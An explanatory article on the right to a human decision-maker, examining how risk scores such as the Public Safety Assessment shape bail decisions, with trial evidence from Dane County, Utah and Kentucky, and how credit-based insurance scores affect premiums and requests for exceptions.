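# The right to a human decision-maker in bail, insurance and job interviews

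## What is the right to a human decision-maker?

The right to a human decision is the claim that a human, and not software alone, should make decisions that seriously affect a person, or at least be able to remake them. The person affected, called the decision subject, may be a defendant seeking release before trial, a customer whose insurer sets a premium or refuses a claim, or a job applicant. The international lawyer Yuval Shany, in *From digital rights to international human rights* (2023), traces the idea to a 1978 French statute that banned relying solely on automated processing for certain decisions about human conduct. It has since spread widely, at least in principle. *The right to human decision*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among those that have endorsed some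 version of it.

People agree more on the phrase than on its meaning. The legal scholar Aziz Huq reviewed European and American law in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) and found no jurisdiction that had defined the right precisely or clearly justified it.

### From past cases to a decision

Much of the software at issue produces risk scores. A risk score is a number that estimates how likely an outcome is, from how similar people behaved in past data. The textbook chapter *Classification* gives the standard definition. Let X stand for the recorded facts about a person and Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 if it happens (the defendant misses court, say) and Y = 0 if it does not. The ideal score is then

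r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x),

which is the frequency of the outcome among people whose recorded facts are x. The chapter compares this to a lookup table. If 1,000 past defendants had the same age, charges and record as the man now before the court, and 150 of them missed a hearing, his score is 0.15. In practice there are seldom enough past cases to fill every row of the table, so a learning algorithm approximates the missing ones. Either way the number describes the people who share his row. It describes him only so far as he resembles them in everything that the table leaves out.

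To turn a score into a decision, somebody has to choose a threshold t and a rule such as "detain if r(x) is greater than t". The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose that detaining a defendant who would have come to court does harm a, and that releasing one who then stays away does harm b. Detaining a person with score r has an expected harm of (1 − r)a and releasing him has an expected harm of rb, so detention does less expected harm when r is greater than a/(a + b). If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 1/2. If a needless detention is three times as bad as a missed hearing, the threshold rises to 3/4, and a defendant with a score of 0.6 who would have been detained under the lower threshold is released. The records of past cases do not contain a and b, so a human has to supply them, and does so before this defendant arrives.

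The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a scoring tool for bail adopted by Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah, is a working example of the same steps. APPR's *Guide to Pretrial Advancement Readiness*, a manual from an initiative that helps courts introduce the tool, describes how the funder Arnold Ventures created it in 2013 from 1.5 million cases in nearly 300 American jurisdictions. Only about half of those cases were usable, because in the others the data were incomplete or the person had been in detention and so had no opportunity to skip a court date. The researchers settled on nine factors: age at arrest, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge is pending, and six items about past convictions, missed court dates and time served. Software adds up the points for each factor and converts the totals into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and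 one for the risk of a new arrest, plus a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent arrest.

Each jurisdiction then writes a local policy that matches scores to conditions of release. APPR's *How the PSA Works* calls this policy a Release Conditions Matrix, and it serves as the threshold. Past failures to appear add points, but the listed factors don't include the reasons for them.

### Automated decisions and decision support

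An automated decision takes effect without a human judging the particular case, as when a bank's website turns down a loan application on the spot. Decision support gives a score or recommendation to a human, who then decides. The designers of the PSA meant it as decision support. A judge sees the scores and the suggested conditions but, as APPR stresses, remains free to order anything the law allows. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) likewise describes the score in law and medicine as usually one input for a human expert.

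A single system can use both software and human decision-makers. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points to a design, so far little researched, in which the software passes its low-confidence cases to a human who could consider further, qualitative information. Of two applicants to the same firm, one could then be judged by software and the other by a human, and perhaps neither would know which had decided their case.

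Many legal versions of the right apply only to decisions "based solely" on automated processing, and *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) observes that systems which supplement human judgement appear to escape a rule with that wording. But decision support does not necessarily leave the decision subject better off. Someone who wants to challenge a decision made with such support has more to find out, because she needs to understand how the human reached it in light of the model's recommendation, as *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) notes. Through habit, a support tool can also end up making the decision. The philosopher Christine Susienka writes in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) that nobody intended COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, as a stand-alone tool, but that in practice it has frequently become one.

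### Three forms of the right

*The right to human decision* distinguishes a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, a right to choose a human decision-maker instead of a machine, and a right to exclude machines entirely from particular kinds of decision. People who agree that there is "a right to a human decision" may have quite different rights in mind.

Under a right to contest, the machine decides first and a person reviews the decision only if someone objects. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank customer who is denied a loan on the website and then phones a member of staff, who reconsiders. An insurer could run the same kind of phone line. This is probably the cheapest form of the right to provide, because most people will not call. But the person affected has to suspect that something went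 wrong and take the trouble to object, and the reviewer starts out knowing the machine's answer.

A person can opt out of automated decision-making without claiming that a decision was wrong. A job applicant who expects the software to score her well could still opt out, even though she would have nothing to contest. The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) proposed that people should be able to leave automated systems for "a human alternative" "where appropriate". *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) finds two rights in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law: a right to contest a given decision and, on a broader reading, a right to object to automated decision-making as such.

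Exclusion bans machines from making certain decisions, whatever the decision subject would have chosen. *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021), a primer on the subject, includes a proposal that states should reserve tasks for humans where using machines would risk violating human dignity. A ban protects people who do not know that software is being used to judge them, and people who fear that asking for special treatment will count against them. But it also prevents anyone from choosing the machine, including a defendant who has good reason to distrust the local judge.

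Legal texts do not always make clear which form of the right they create. Article 22 gives people "the right not to be subject to" certain automated decisions. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* leaves open whether those words create a right to object or a general prohibition, while *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* reports that they are generally assumed to create a prohibition. The difference matters most for people who do not object, because a mere right to object would leave them subject to automated decisions.

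### Legal right, moral right and preference

A legal right exists where a legislature, a court or a treaty has created one. A moral right, if there is one here, would hold even where the law is silent, and would be a reason to change the law. Human rights law falls between the two because it is meant to give legal force to rights that people already have. Shany counts a right as a human right if everyone has it, nobody can lose it, and states have duties to secure it. In 2023 he judged that the right to a human decision was well on its way to meeting these conditions. He is more reserved about the law in general in a white paper on AI and human rights, where he finds that international human rights law has so far made few if any effective adjustments to AI.

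Susienka argues that a person whom a court sentences to life in prison, or to whom an insurer denies cover for a life-saving treatment, morally deserves a decision-maker who appreciates what is at stake for that particular life. Her claim would hold even if human experts agreed that the machine had decided correctly. She limits it to some high-stakes decisions within relationships that already carry duties, such as those between judge and defendant or doctor and patient, and would leave the exact boundaries to public deliberation. Bail fits this description fairly easily. A first-round job interview is harder to place, because it is not obvious what an employer owes a stranger who applies.

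A right of either kind differs from a preference. Many people prefer dealing with other people, and Huq cites a 2018 survey in which a majority of patients preferred seeing a doctor in person to virtual care. A preference gives an institution a reason to offer a human when the cost is modest, but preferences change. In *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), the law professor Cary Coglianese points to customers who are happy to sell a car through an app or settle an eBay dispute with no human involved, and he thinks people may one day claim a right to a machine's decision instead. The car example is weak evidence about bail because, unlike a customer who dislikes the app, a defendant cannot go elsewhere. Coglianese's challenge is still fair, and anyone who asserts a right needs a reason that holds even for someone who is alone in wanting a human, and even when providing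 one is expensive.

### What the human is supposed to add

The reasons given for this right are mostly that a human decision-maker might listen to the person affected, weigh her circumstances, and answer for the decision.

Being heard means having a chance to tell the decision-maker one's side and have it considered. This is central to the version of the right in Convention 108+, a Council of Europe data protection treaty of 2018. The treaty gives individuals a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing "without having his or her views taken into consideration".

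Having one's circumstances weighed means receiving an individualised judgement, based on the facts of one's own case and not only on membership of a statistical group. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automation pushes decisions towards quantifiable data and away from qualitative elements. This shift does little harm in weather forecasting but may do a great deal in decisions about people's lives. Huq records one such complaint from the public, that risk scores for child abuse ignore a parent's efforts to turn their life around.

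The remaining good is having a person who answers for the decision. On the American Philosophical Association's blog, Susienka (2023) imagines an applicant whom a computer has turned down. The applicant probably cannot ask the computer for reasons, blaming it would do no good, and she may not know whom to petition. Besides someone to complain to, Susienka wants somebody to "bear the moral weight" of a grave decision, even when the decision is right. She thinks withholding this denies the person recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect owed to anyone simply as a person.

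A decision can provide one of these goods without the others. A judge may listen patiently and then apply a fixed schedule. A claims handler may study a thick file without ever speaking to the claimant, and a company director may accept responsibility for a system while knowing nothing about any single case. Some benefits that seem to come from these goods could also come from accuracy alone. Huq retells a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil about Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost a claim to federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her in error. The mistake was found only when "one conscientious human being" looked into it. The story is a good argument for checking, but a weaker argument for a right to a human decision than it first appears, since an accurate program would have served Taylor just as well.

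### Is any decision purely a machine's?

Huq thinks the distinction between human and machine decisions fails if taken literally, because people are involved in machine decisions at every stage. Engineers choose the type of model, and in a neural network (a model made of layers of simple connected units) they also choose how many layers to build and how to connect them. People select and label the training data, which usually record what other people did. A history of arrests, for example, reflects the assumptions of the officers who made them. Once the system is running, people have to correct its results and maintain the machines. The threshold in the bail example also depends on somebody's decision about how much a needless detention matters. If any human involvement makes a decision human, every decision qualifies and the right guarantees nothing.

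Huq responds by asking when the human judgement takes place. The engineers did their work before the person being judged appeared, and he calls it "cold comfort" to her that one of them once calibrated the machine. To have content, the right must require either human judgement after the system has classified this particular person or the removal of the machine altogether. Huq compares this to the legal distinction between rules and standards. A legislature fixes the content of a rule in advance, as with a speed limit, whereas a court gives content to a standard such as "drive with reasonable care" when it looks back at what the driver did.

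The repair gives the right a definite meaning but leaves open why the timing should matter. Huq warns that without an answer the demand would amount to "something like an aesthetic preference", and he rejects a general right. The three goods suggest a possible answer. An engineer who sets a model's weights in March cannot hear a defendant whom the police arrest in June, and cannot know why he missed his last court date. Although she can answer for the model, she can hardly answer for its effect on him. If people are owed these goods, somebody has to be there when their case comes up.

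A human's presence at the right time may not be enough, because Huq's test also concerns the quality of the human's involvement. He notes that the GDPR leaves open what "meaningful" review requires. A reviewer might reconsider the whole case on its merits, or might only confirm that the software ran properly on the correct file. Both reviews can happen at the right time, but only the first gives the reviewer occasion to hear the person or weigh her circumstances. Huq's analysis covers only decisions by the state, so it applies directly to bail courts, but an insurer or a private employer may owe people less than a court does, or owe it for different reasons.

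## What happens to a bail hearing when a risk score is used?

### What a bail decision settles

A bail decision settles whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In the United States, a judge usually makes it soon after the arrest, at a hearing called the first appearance. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual pattern. Almost every jurisdiction lets the judge release a defendant on only a promise to return. The judge can also attach conditions, such as monitoring or cash bail, which is money the defendant must deposit with the court to be released. Because the defendant has not been found guilty, there is a consensus that judges should avoid jail before trial unless release would be risky enough. They mainly weigh the risks that the defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. State laws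 differ on how to balance these risks, and one New York statute concerns only the risk of missing court.

McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, describes the case of Keith White, whom police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested in August 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. Judge Megan Thornton set bail at $7,500, which White could not pay, and he spent the next 83 days in jail before his trial. McKay notes that people can lose their jobs after even a few days in jail. People in jail are also more likely to plead guilty, so a bail decision can affect the outcome of the case.

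Judges in American bail courts normally use risk scores as an aid and still make the decision themselves. Fresno County's handout *Using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* describes a judge who considers the score along with both lawyers' arguments and the person's circumstances. On paper, then, a bail court that uses a score already meets the minimum demand for a human decision-maker, but it is an open question whether the judge still hears the defendant and weighs what the score leaves out.

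Many courts use risk scores. *Where Are PRAI Being Used*, an undated survey of pretrial risk assessment instruments, counts 11 whole states and 178 further counties that use one of the common national tools, and more than 50 counties that have written or adapted their own. Four states use the PSA statewide, and counties elsewhere are still adopting it. *Implementing the PSA*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), lists Inyo County as adopting it in 2025 and El Dorado County in 2026.

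### From nine factors to a recommendation

APPR's publicly available *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists every factor in the PSA and its points. The points for the two scores that run from 1 to 6 are as follows.

| Factor | Points for missing court | Points for a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | none | 2 |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 |
| Any past conviction | 1 | none |
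| Past misdemeanour conviction | none | 1 |
| Past felony conviction | none | 1 |
| Past violent convictions | none | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for two or more | 1 for one, 2 for two or more |
| Missed court date more than two years ago | 1 | none |
| Past sentence to jail or prison | none | 2 |

For missing court, 0 points give a score of 1, 1 point gives 2, 2 points give 3, 3 or 4 points give 4, 5 or 6 points give 5, and the maximum of 7 gives 6. The bands for a new arrest are wider: 1 or 2 points give a score of 2, and 9 to 13 points give a 6. The violence flag has its own point count. A violent current charge adds 2 points, or 3 if the defendant is 20 or younger. A pending charge and a past conviction add 1 each, and past violent convictions add at most 2. A defendant with 4 or more points is flagged.

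In this scheme, two missed court dates within two years add 4 points to the score for missing court, which has a maximum of 7. All the other factors combined can add at most 3.

APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids staff from calculating the scores by hand, because people make mistakes, and requires them to print the result for each factor on the report. A defence lawyer can therefore see which entries in the record produced the score, while many people who face an automated decision get far less information.

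The local table, or Release Conditions Matrix, then converts the scores into a level of supervision. The score for missing court sets the row, and the score for a new arrest sets the column. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), a study of how judges respond to explanations of the PSA, reports that local officials such as judges, prosecutors and public defenders choose the recommendations together, based on local policy goals, statutes and the services they can afford. APPR's *Guide to the Release Condition Matrix* says the table should not include detention, because state and federal law determine who is eligible for detention and the table applies only after a judge has decided on release. But in the table that the City of New Orleans publishes, the highest of five risk levels comes with a recommendation for a detention hearing, and a violence flag moves a defendant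 up one level.

### A missed court date and a hospital stay

For example, police arrest a 30-year-old man for shoplifting. He has one old misdemeanour conviction, with no jail sentence, and no other pending charges. Last year he missed one hearing in another case while he was in hospital, and the court issued a warrant. The prosecutor later dropped that case.

Without the missed hearing, he would have 1 point for the risk of missing court and 1 for the risk of a new arrest, which gives him a score of 2 on both. The missed hearing adds 2 points to the first total and 1 to the second. His score for missing court rises from 2 to 4, but his score for a new arrest stays at 2 because totals of 1 and 2 points both give that score.

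The effect on him depends on the county. Tuolumne County (2024), in California, lists an estimated chance of appearing in court beside each score, and his falls from 85% to 73%. The county's table moves him from Release Level 1 to Release Level 2. In Superior Court of Calaveras County's *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, both pairs of scores fall under Level 1, so the hospital stay makes no difference. He gets stricter supervision in Tuolumne than in Calaveras because local officials assigned the scores to release levels differently.

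Arizona Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) covers a case like his, in which an interviewee claims to have been in hospital and physically unable to attend court. The absence still counts, but "this information can be brought to the judicial officer's attention". The dropped case doesn't help him either, since an absence counts even if the court later dismissed the charges or nobody can show that he received the summons. If he had been due before one judge at one time on two separate cases, his single day in hospital would count as two absences. That would give him 5 points and a score of 5 for missing court, with a score of 3 for a new arrest, and even Calaveras County would then place him at Level 2.

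If he had been in jail that day instead of in hospital, the absence would not have counted. The state has records of whom it is holding, but it learns about a hospital stay only if someone mentions it, and the manual bars assessors from using anything a person reports about himself. This rule is reasonable, both because assessors would have trouble verifying such reports and because the manual requires every court to use the same definitions as the researchers who built the tool, without which the predictions would be less accurate.

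The score of 4 may be an accurate average for people with his record, some of whom fled while others overslept or were ill. A judge would need to know why he missed court to tell which of these he is, but the reason can affect the decision only if someone raises it and the judge is willing to consider it.

### What a judge hears

Whether a score displaces anything depends on how much the judge would have heard without it. A hearing of a few minutes may leave no time for the hospital story even without a score. In Dane County, Wisconsin, where Imai and colleagues ran an experiment on the PSA, the judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. The defence lawyer sometimes added how long the defendant had lived in the area and whether he had a job or family there, usually based on an earlier interview by a paralegal. The prosecutor sometimes added details about the arrest or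 the criminal record. A defendant whose lawyer lacked this information went before the judge with little more than the police account.

Older research suggests that judges use only part of what they hear. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on courts and algorithms, cites a 1975 study by Ebbesen and Konecni in which judges claimed to weigh many factors when setting bail but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. It also describes a later experiment by Dhami and Ayton, in which a rule with only two factors best described the bail decisions of about three quarters of the participants. A hearing of this kind gives the defendant a human decision-maker but not much individualised judgement, so it would be unfair to blame a risk score for the lack of it.

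*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) explains that a Utah judge makes the first decision about release without a hearing, by logging into an online system and reading a file. The file contains the charges and a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, and the judge can search for the criminal record. Neither the defendant nor any lawyer makes a statement. A later hearing may change the decision, but a defendant who cannot pay bail waits for it in jail. If he was in hospital when he missed court, nobody has a chance to tell the judge before the first decision, whether or not the file contains a score. The lack of a hearing is due to the procedure, but a score arguably makes it easier to accept because the file then looks more complete.

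### The Dane County trial

The best evidence on what judges do with a risk score comes from experiments that show it to them in only some cases. Imai and colleagues (2020) believe that theirs in Dane County was the first randomised trial of an algorithmic risk score on real judicial decisions. It enrolled cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival, and staff calculated the PSA for every one. The judge received a printout only if the case number was even. The printout gave the scores, the record behind them and a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which is release on a signed promise to return. Prosecutors could not steer a case into either group because only the clerk knew which numbers were coming up.

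The published analyses cover only each person's first arrest in the first 12 months of cases, 1,891 in all. Without the printout, 705 of 943 defendants got a signature bond, and with it 705 of 948 did, so the score made almost no difference on this measure.

The printout changed some individual decisions. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared each decision with the recommendation, whether or not the judge had seen it. The two matched in about 70% of cases without the printout and about 75% with it, a rise of 5.6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0. Percentages calculated from their counts show that cash bail fell from 15% to 11% of cases where a signature bond was recommended, and rose from 43% to 52% where cash bail was recommended. These changes cancelled out in the total, but some defendants presumably went home,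 and others paid bail or stayed in jail, because their case number was even.

The judge did not treat the recommendation as an order. When given a printout that recommended cash bail, the judge still gave a signature bond in 162 of 335 cases.

Measuring whether the decisions got better is harder. A judge can make a mistake by demanding cash from someone who would have come to court and stayed out of trouble without it, or by releasing someone on a signature who then misses court or commits a new crime. Only the second kind of mistake is visible, because once the judge demands cash, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done without it. Random assignment partly solves this problem. The two groups of defendants should be alike on average, so researchers can use the difference in visible failures to work out how the overall error rates differ, even though each group's error rate remains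 unknown. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes, and their estimates were fairly precise. They also estimated that always following the recommendation would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed, particularly for non-white defendants.

Racial gaps in the judge's decisions barely changed, but the gap between men and women seems to have widened. Imai and colleagues (2020) found suggestive evidence that the score made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards high-risk men. The PSA does not use gender, so if this effect is real, it came from how the judge used the score.

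These results are interim and come from a single county, and the 2024 analysis covers only around 40% of the cases in the trial. The findings on missed court dates deserve more caution than the rest, because the earlier analysis records a missed date in 29.4% of cases and the later one, which uses slightly updated data, in 18%. A judge who sees the score in half of all cases may also be influenced by it in the other half, which would hide part of its effect. Imai and colleagues assume that one case did not influence another and report some evidence for this. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate additional judges with various biases and measure how far those biases would shift the estimated effect.

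The trial offers modest reassurance to someone who fears that a score will crowd out the hearing. The judge rejected nearly half of the recommendations for cash bail, and so was not simply following them. But the trial did not record what the judge paid attention to, so it cannot show whether the judge rejected a recommendation after hearing about a defendant's job and family or out of a habit of leniency toward every defendant.

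### The Utah trial

The newest results come from Utah, where the same research group ran a similar trial in four counties. The data cover 9,855 cases, all handled on paper without a hearing. The trial randomized defendants rather than cases, so a defendant who was arrested again stayed in the same group.

Here the recommendations were more lenient than the judges' decisions. Judges released about 18% of defendants without cash bail when they had no score, and about 24% when they had one. Cases in which the judge demanded cash although the recommendation was release fell from 52.7% of the total to 46.1%, but were still the most common outcome in both groups. The score therefore seems to have moved decisions towards release.

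A score may matter more when there is no hearing, since a judge with little information has more use for it. The comparison between Utah and Dane County can't establish this. The Dane County judge was already releasing three quarters of defendants without cash bail and received recommendations that tended to be harsher than the judge's own decisions, whereas the Utah judges received milder ones. Laws, local habits and the mix of defendants also differ. The comparison does show how much depends on the place. The two courts' rates of release without cash bail differ by around 50 percentage points, and the largest effect of the score in either trial is a small fraction of that.

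Imai and colleagues also conclude from the Utah trial that a risk score estimates what a defendant will do if the judge releases him, not whether cash bail would help. Courts nevertheless tend to read a high score as a reason to intervene. Some defendants will return to court with or without bail, some will return only if money is at stake, and some won't return either way. For others, the demand for cash may make matters worse. Two defendants with the same score can belong to different groups. Statistics might eventually help to sort them, and Imai and colleagues propose a framework for doing so. A hearing can sometimes do it more directly. If a defendant explains that he missed court because he had no lift, the judge learns that he needs transport rather than a larger bond.

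### New recommendations in Kentucky

Kentucky provides a different kind of test because the recommendation there changed while the score stayed the same. McKay reports the economist Alex Albright's study of a June 2011 law. The state had used scores since 1976. Its version at the time, which was not the PSA, had twelve questions worth up to 24 points in total. Judges learned only whether a defendant's risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24). Some questions went beyond the criminal record. A defendant got 2 points for lacking a verified local address held for at least a year, and 1 for lacking a verified means of support.

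In the months before the law, 90% of cases fell into the low or moderate categories, but judges released defendants without money bail in only 32% of those cases. To reduce jail costs, the legislature recommended no money bail for both categories in the new law. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

Albright compared defendants just below and just above the cutoff. A defendant with 13 points poses nearly the same risk as one with 14, but after June 2011 only the one with 13 received a recommendation of release. Lenient decisions rose by 50% for defendants just below the cutoff and did not change for those just above it. The scores had not become more informative, so the recommendation itself must have influenced the judges' decisions.

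Her explanation is that judges want to avoid blame. A judge who releases someone without bail can be proved wrong in public if the defendant disappears or commits a crime, but nobody learns of the mistake when a judge jails someone who would have behaved well. This gives judges a reason to be harsher. When a statute recommends release, some of the blame for a bad outcome falls on the legislature, so leniency becomes safer for the judge.

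If Albright is right, the recommendation changed, among other things, who is held responsible for the decision. Defendants near the cut-off were better off with a judge who felt less exposed to blame, and it is hard to see what they lost. But a recommendation to detain would shield a harsh judge in the same way, and McKay notes that new recommendations increased detention in immigration cases. When local officials draw the line between two levels in their table, they are probably also deciding which choices a judge can make without bearing the blame alone. However, the estimate covers only people close to the cut-off, and Kentucky's recommendation was backed by a statute, which a county's table may not be.

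### How far judges rely on scores

Other research mostly agrees with the Dane County findings. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They cite Viljoen and colleagues' review of 22 studies, which found small reductions in incarceration, although more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Lawson and colleagues reviewed 21 articles and found little evidence that the tools widen racial gaps, but they also said there were too few good studies. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign so far that judges rely too heavily on the scores (automation bias). The influence of a sentencing tool that Stevenson and Doleac studied in Virginia seems to have shrunk over the years.

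Judges sometimes depart from a score for reasons that a defendant would not welcome. Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia judges gave some offenders shorter sentences than recommended based on their age, marital status and employment, which suggests that the judges considered their circumstances. Stevenson and Doleac also found that departures were associated with longer sentences for black offenders. Angelova and colleagues studied 62 bail judges and, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found that a minority did better than the algorithm's recommendations. These judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which barely predicts whether someone will miss court or offend again.

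Both kinds of judge looked beyond the score at the particular person, which is what a defendant wants when he asks for a human. The man who was in hospital has good reason to want such a judge, because the PSA form has no box for why he was absent. But if he also lives across the state line, a judge who is free to consider his circumstances could jail him because of it.

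## What happens to personal circumstances when an insurer automates prices and claims?

A driver who buys car insurance rarely gets a hearing. She enters her details on a website or gives them to an agent, and a formula sets her price. If she later crashes or falls ill, the insurer must then decide whether to pay her claim. Her personal circumstances matter to both decisions, but in different ways, because the price is a prediction of what customers like her will cost, while the claim concerns something that has already happened to her and a contract that may or may not cover it.

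### Pooling and actuarial fairness

Suppose 1,000 drivers each risk a crash that costs $10,000, and 50 of them crash in a typical year. The losses come to $500,000, so an insurer can cover everyone for $500 each, leaving aside its own costs and profit. Nobody knows in advance which 50 will crash. Under this arrangement, called risk pooling, the premiums of the 950 who don't crash help pay for the losses of those who do.

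Now suppose the insurer finds a recorded fact that splits the drivers into two groups of 500. In one group 10 people crash each year, and in the other 40 do. A driver's expected cost is the chance of a crash multiplied by the loss, which is 0.02 × $10,000 = $200 in the safer group and 0.08 × $10,000 = $800 in the riskier one. Actuarial fairness is the principle that each customer should pay according to expected cost. By that standard the single price of $500 is unfair, because the safer drivers pay $300 a year towards other people's crashes. Competition also pushes insurers towards separate prices. If a rival offers the safer drivers $200, they will leave, and an insurer that still charges $500 will keep only the customers who cost it an average of $800.

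The $800 price is based on a group, and 460 of the 500 people who pay it will not crash this year. Ethicists have long asked whether it is right to judge a person by such a generalisation, and insurers were doing this long before machine learning. The sociologist Barbara Kiviat, in *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019), describes past fights over pricing by race, sex, marital status and occupation. As early as the 1880s, some American states banned life insurers from charging black customers more than white ones. But in the early twentieth century, most states also wrote actuarial fairness into law, forbidding price differences unless they reflect differences in expected losses and expenses. Insurers have usually won later disputes by pointing out that a factor predicts costs.

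### Credit scores and car insurance

A credit-based insurance score applies this method to a person's borrowing history. NCOIL's *Model Act Regarding Use of Credit Information in Personal Insurance* (2025), a template for state laws from the National Council of Insurance Legislators, defines it as a number that a model derives at least partly from credit information to predict someone's future insurance losses. Banks use the same credit reports to predict whether people will repay loans. By the early 1990s, Fair Isaac, the company behind the best-known lending scores, had also worked out how to predict outcomes that matter to car insurers.

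Insurers' use of credit scores has a large effect on prices. Consumer Federation of America (2023), a group that campaigns to reform the practice, found that American drivers with clean records and excellent credit paid an average of $470 a year for the minimum cover that states require. Drivers with equally clean records paid $701 if their credit was fair and $1,012 if it was poor. For home insurance, Consumer Federation of America (2025) reported that a low score typically adds $1,996 a year, roughly doubling the bill.

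Insurers say credit scores make pricing more accurate. In Insurance Journal's *AIA SAYS CREDIT SCORING EXPANDS CONSUMER CHOICE, MAKES PRICING MORE ACCURATE* (2003), a lawyer for a trade association argues that the scores also gave customers more choice by making the market larger and more competitive. The argument is plausible, since an insurer that can set a price for a risky customer has less reason to turn her away. But it doesn't help a customer whose price has doubled even though she hasn't had an accident.

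### Why legislators asked for a reason

Kiviat studied more than 6,600 pages of documents and 28 hours of recordings from the American dispute over these scores, which included five congressional hearings and at least 17 state investigations. Regulators at first doubted that credit history predicted insurance losses, but most accepted that it did after a series of statistical studies. They then asked why it did, although under actuarial fairness the prediction alone should have been enough to settle the dispute.

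People in the industry found the question unreasonable. The actuary Michael Miller told a Florida hearing in 2009 that nobody can know why any rating factor works, and that even past accidents do not cause future ones. He had a point about statistics, but most officials wanted a believable story to help them judge whether people with low scores deserved to pay more, rather than a statistical proof.

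Two explanations fit the correlation between insurance scores and claims. The industry's was that people who are careless with their loans are also careless drivers. The other was money. Jay Bradford, the insurance commissioner of Arkansas, pointed out that people with higher incomes choose higher deductibles (the part of a loss that the customer pays) and often don't bother to claim for a few hundred dollars, whereas someone on the minimum wage has to. Because an insurance score predicts claims rather than crashes, a low-income driver could get a bad score without being any more likely to crash. Officials were generally willing to let insurers charge more for carelessness, but many balked at letting them charge more for low pay.

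Legislators also asked how people came to have low scores. A customer who ignores her bills and one who can't pay them because she has lost her job may look identical in a credit file. Legislators then took the score apart to distinguish between people it had treated as alike, which Kiviat calls "de-commensuration". The model act, for instance, bars insurers from counting medical debts in collection against a customer. It also requires them to treat several mortgage enquiries within 30 days as one, since shopping around for a loan is sensible.

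Kiviat's evidence comes mainly from public proceedings, so it shows which arguments officials were prepared to make in public more reliably than it shows their motives. In a later national survey, *Which Data Fairly Differentiate*, she found that ordinary Americans also draw strong moral distinctions between types of data, even after learning that the data predict claims.

Few officials went as far as banning insurers from using credit scores. A ban would end the extra charge for people with poor credit, but it would also take a discount away from people with good credit, who are voters too. Polls in 2006 suggested that Oregon voters would approve a ban. Insurers then spent $5 million campaigning for the scores, and according to Kiviat the industry turned opinion against such bans by arguing that people with good credit should not subsidise people with bad credit. Lawmakers proposed bans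 dozens of times, but only two passed after extended legislative debate, in Massachusetts for car insurance and in Maryland for home insurance.

### A request for an exception

Most legislators settled for letting customers explain their circumstances. Under the model act's rule on "extraordinary life circumstances", an insurer must make "reasonable exceptions" for a customer who asks in writing and whose credit has suffered directly from a listed event. The list covers declared catastrophes, serious illness or injury of the customer or an immediate family member, the death of a spouse, child or parent, divorce, identity theft, involuntary job loss of at least three months and military deployment overseas. Insurers may add other events. According to the Washington State Senate's *Senate Bill Report SB 5409* (2021), more than 20 states had adopted some form of the act with this rule.

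Suppose a driver in Michigan has a clean record and excellent credit and pays the average premium of $470. Her employer closes, she is out of work for five months, and she falls behind on two credit cards and a loan. When her policy renews, the insurer obtains a new score, which puts her among customers with poor credit. Her premium rises to $1,012, although her driving has not changed.

Under the model act, the insurer has to tell her why by describing up to four main factors. "Poor credit history" would be too vague, but a stock explanation from the company that supplies the score is enough. LexisNexis, one such supplier, has a numbered list of them. For bankruptcies, liens and court judgments, it tells customers that people with these records have more insurance losses and that paying off the debt will not affect the score. She can learn from such an explanation what the model counted,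 but not that the reason for a late payment could matter, so the insurer has a separate duty to tell customers that exceptions exist.

She then has to write a letter. Farm Bureau Insurance of Michigan's *Reasonable Exceptions Due to Extraordinary Life Circumstances* gives customers 60 days from the renewal to mail it to an address in Lansing. She states which event occurred and how it affected her credit, and encloses a copy of the termination notice to prove that she did not leave by choice. She must also show that the job loss had a "direct and meaningful impact" on her credit, which Michigan Legislature's *MCL 500.2154* allows insurers to require. The obvious way is to compare the dates of the late payments on her credit report with the date on the termination notice. Her case would be weaker if she had already missed a payment the month before she lost her job. The company reviews the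 file and replies within 30 days.

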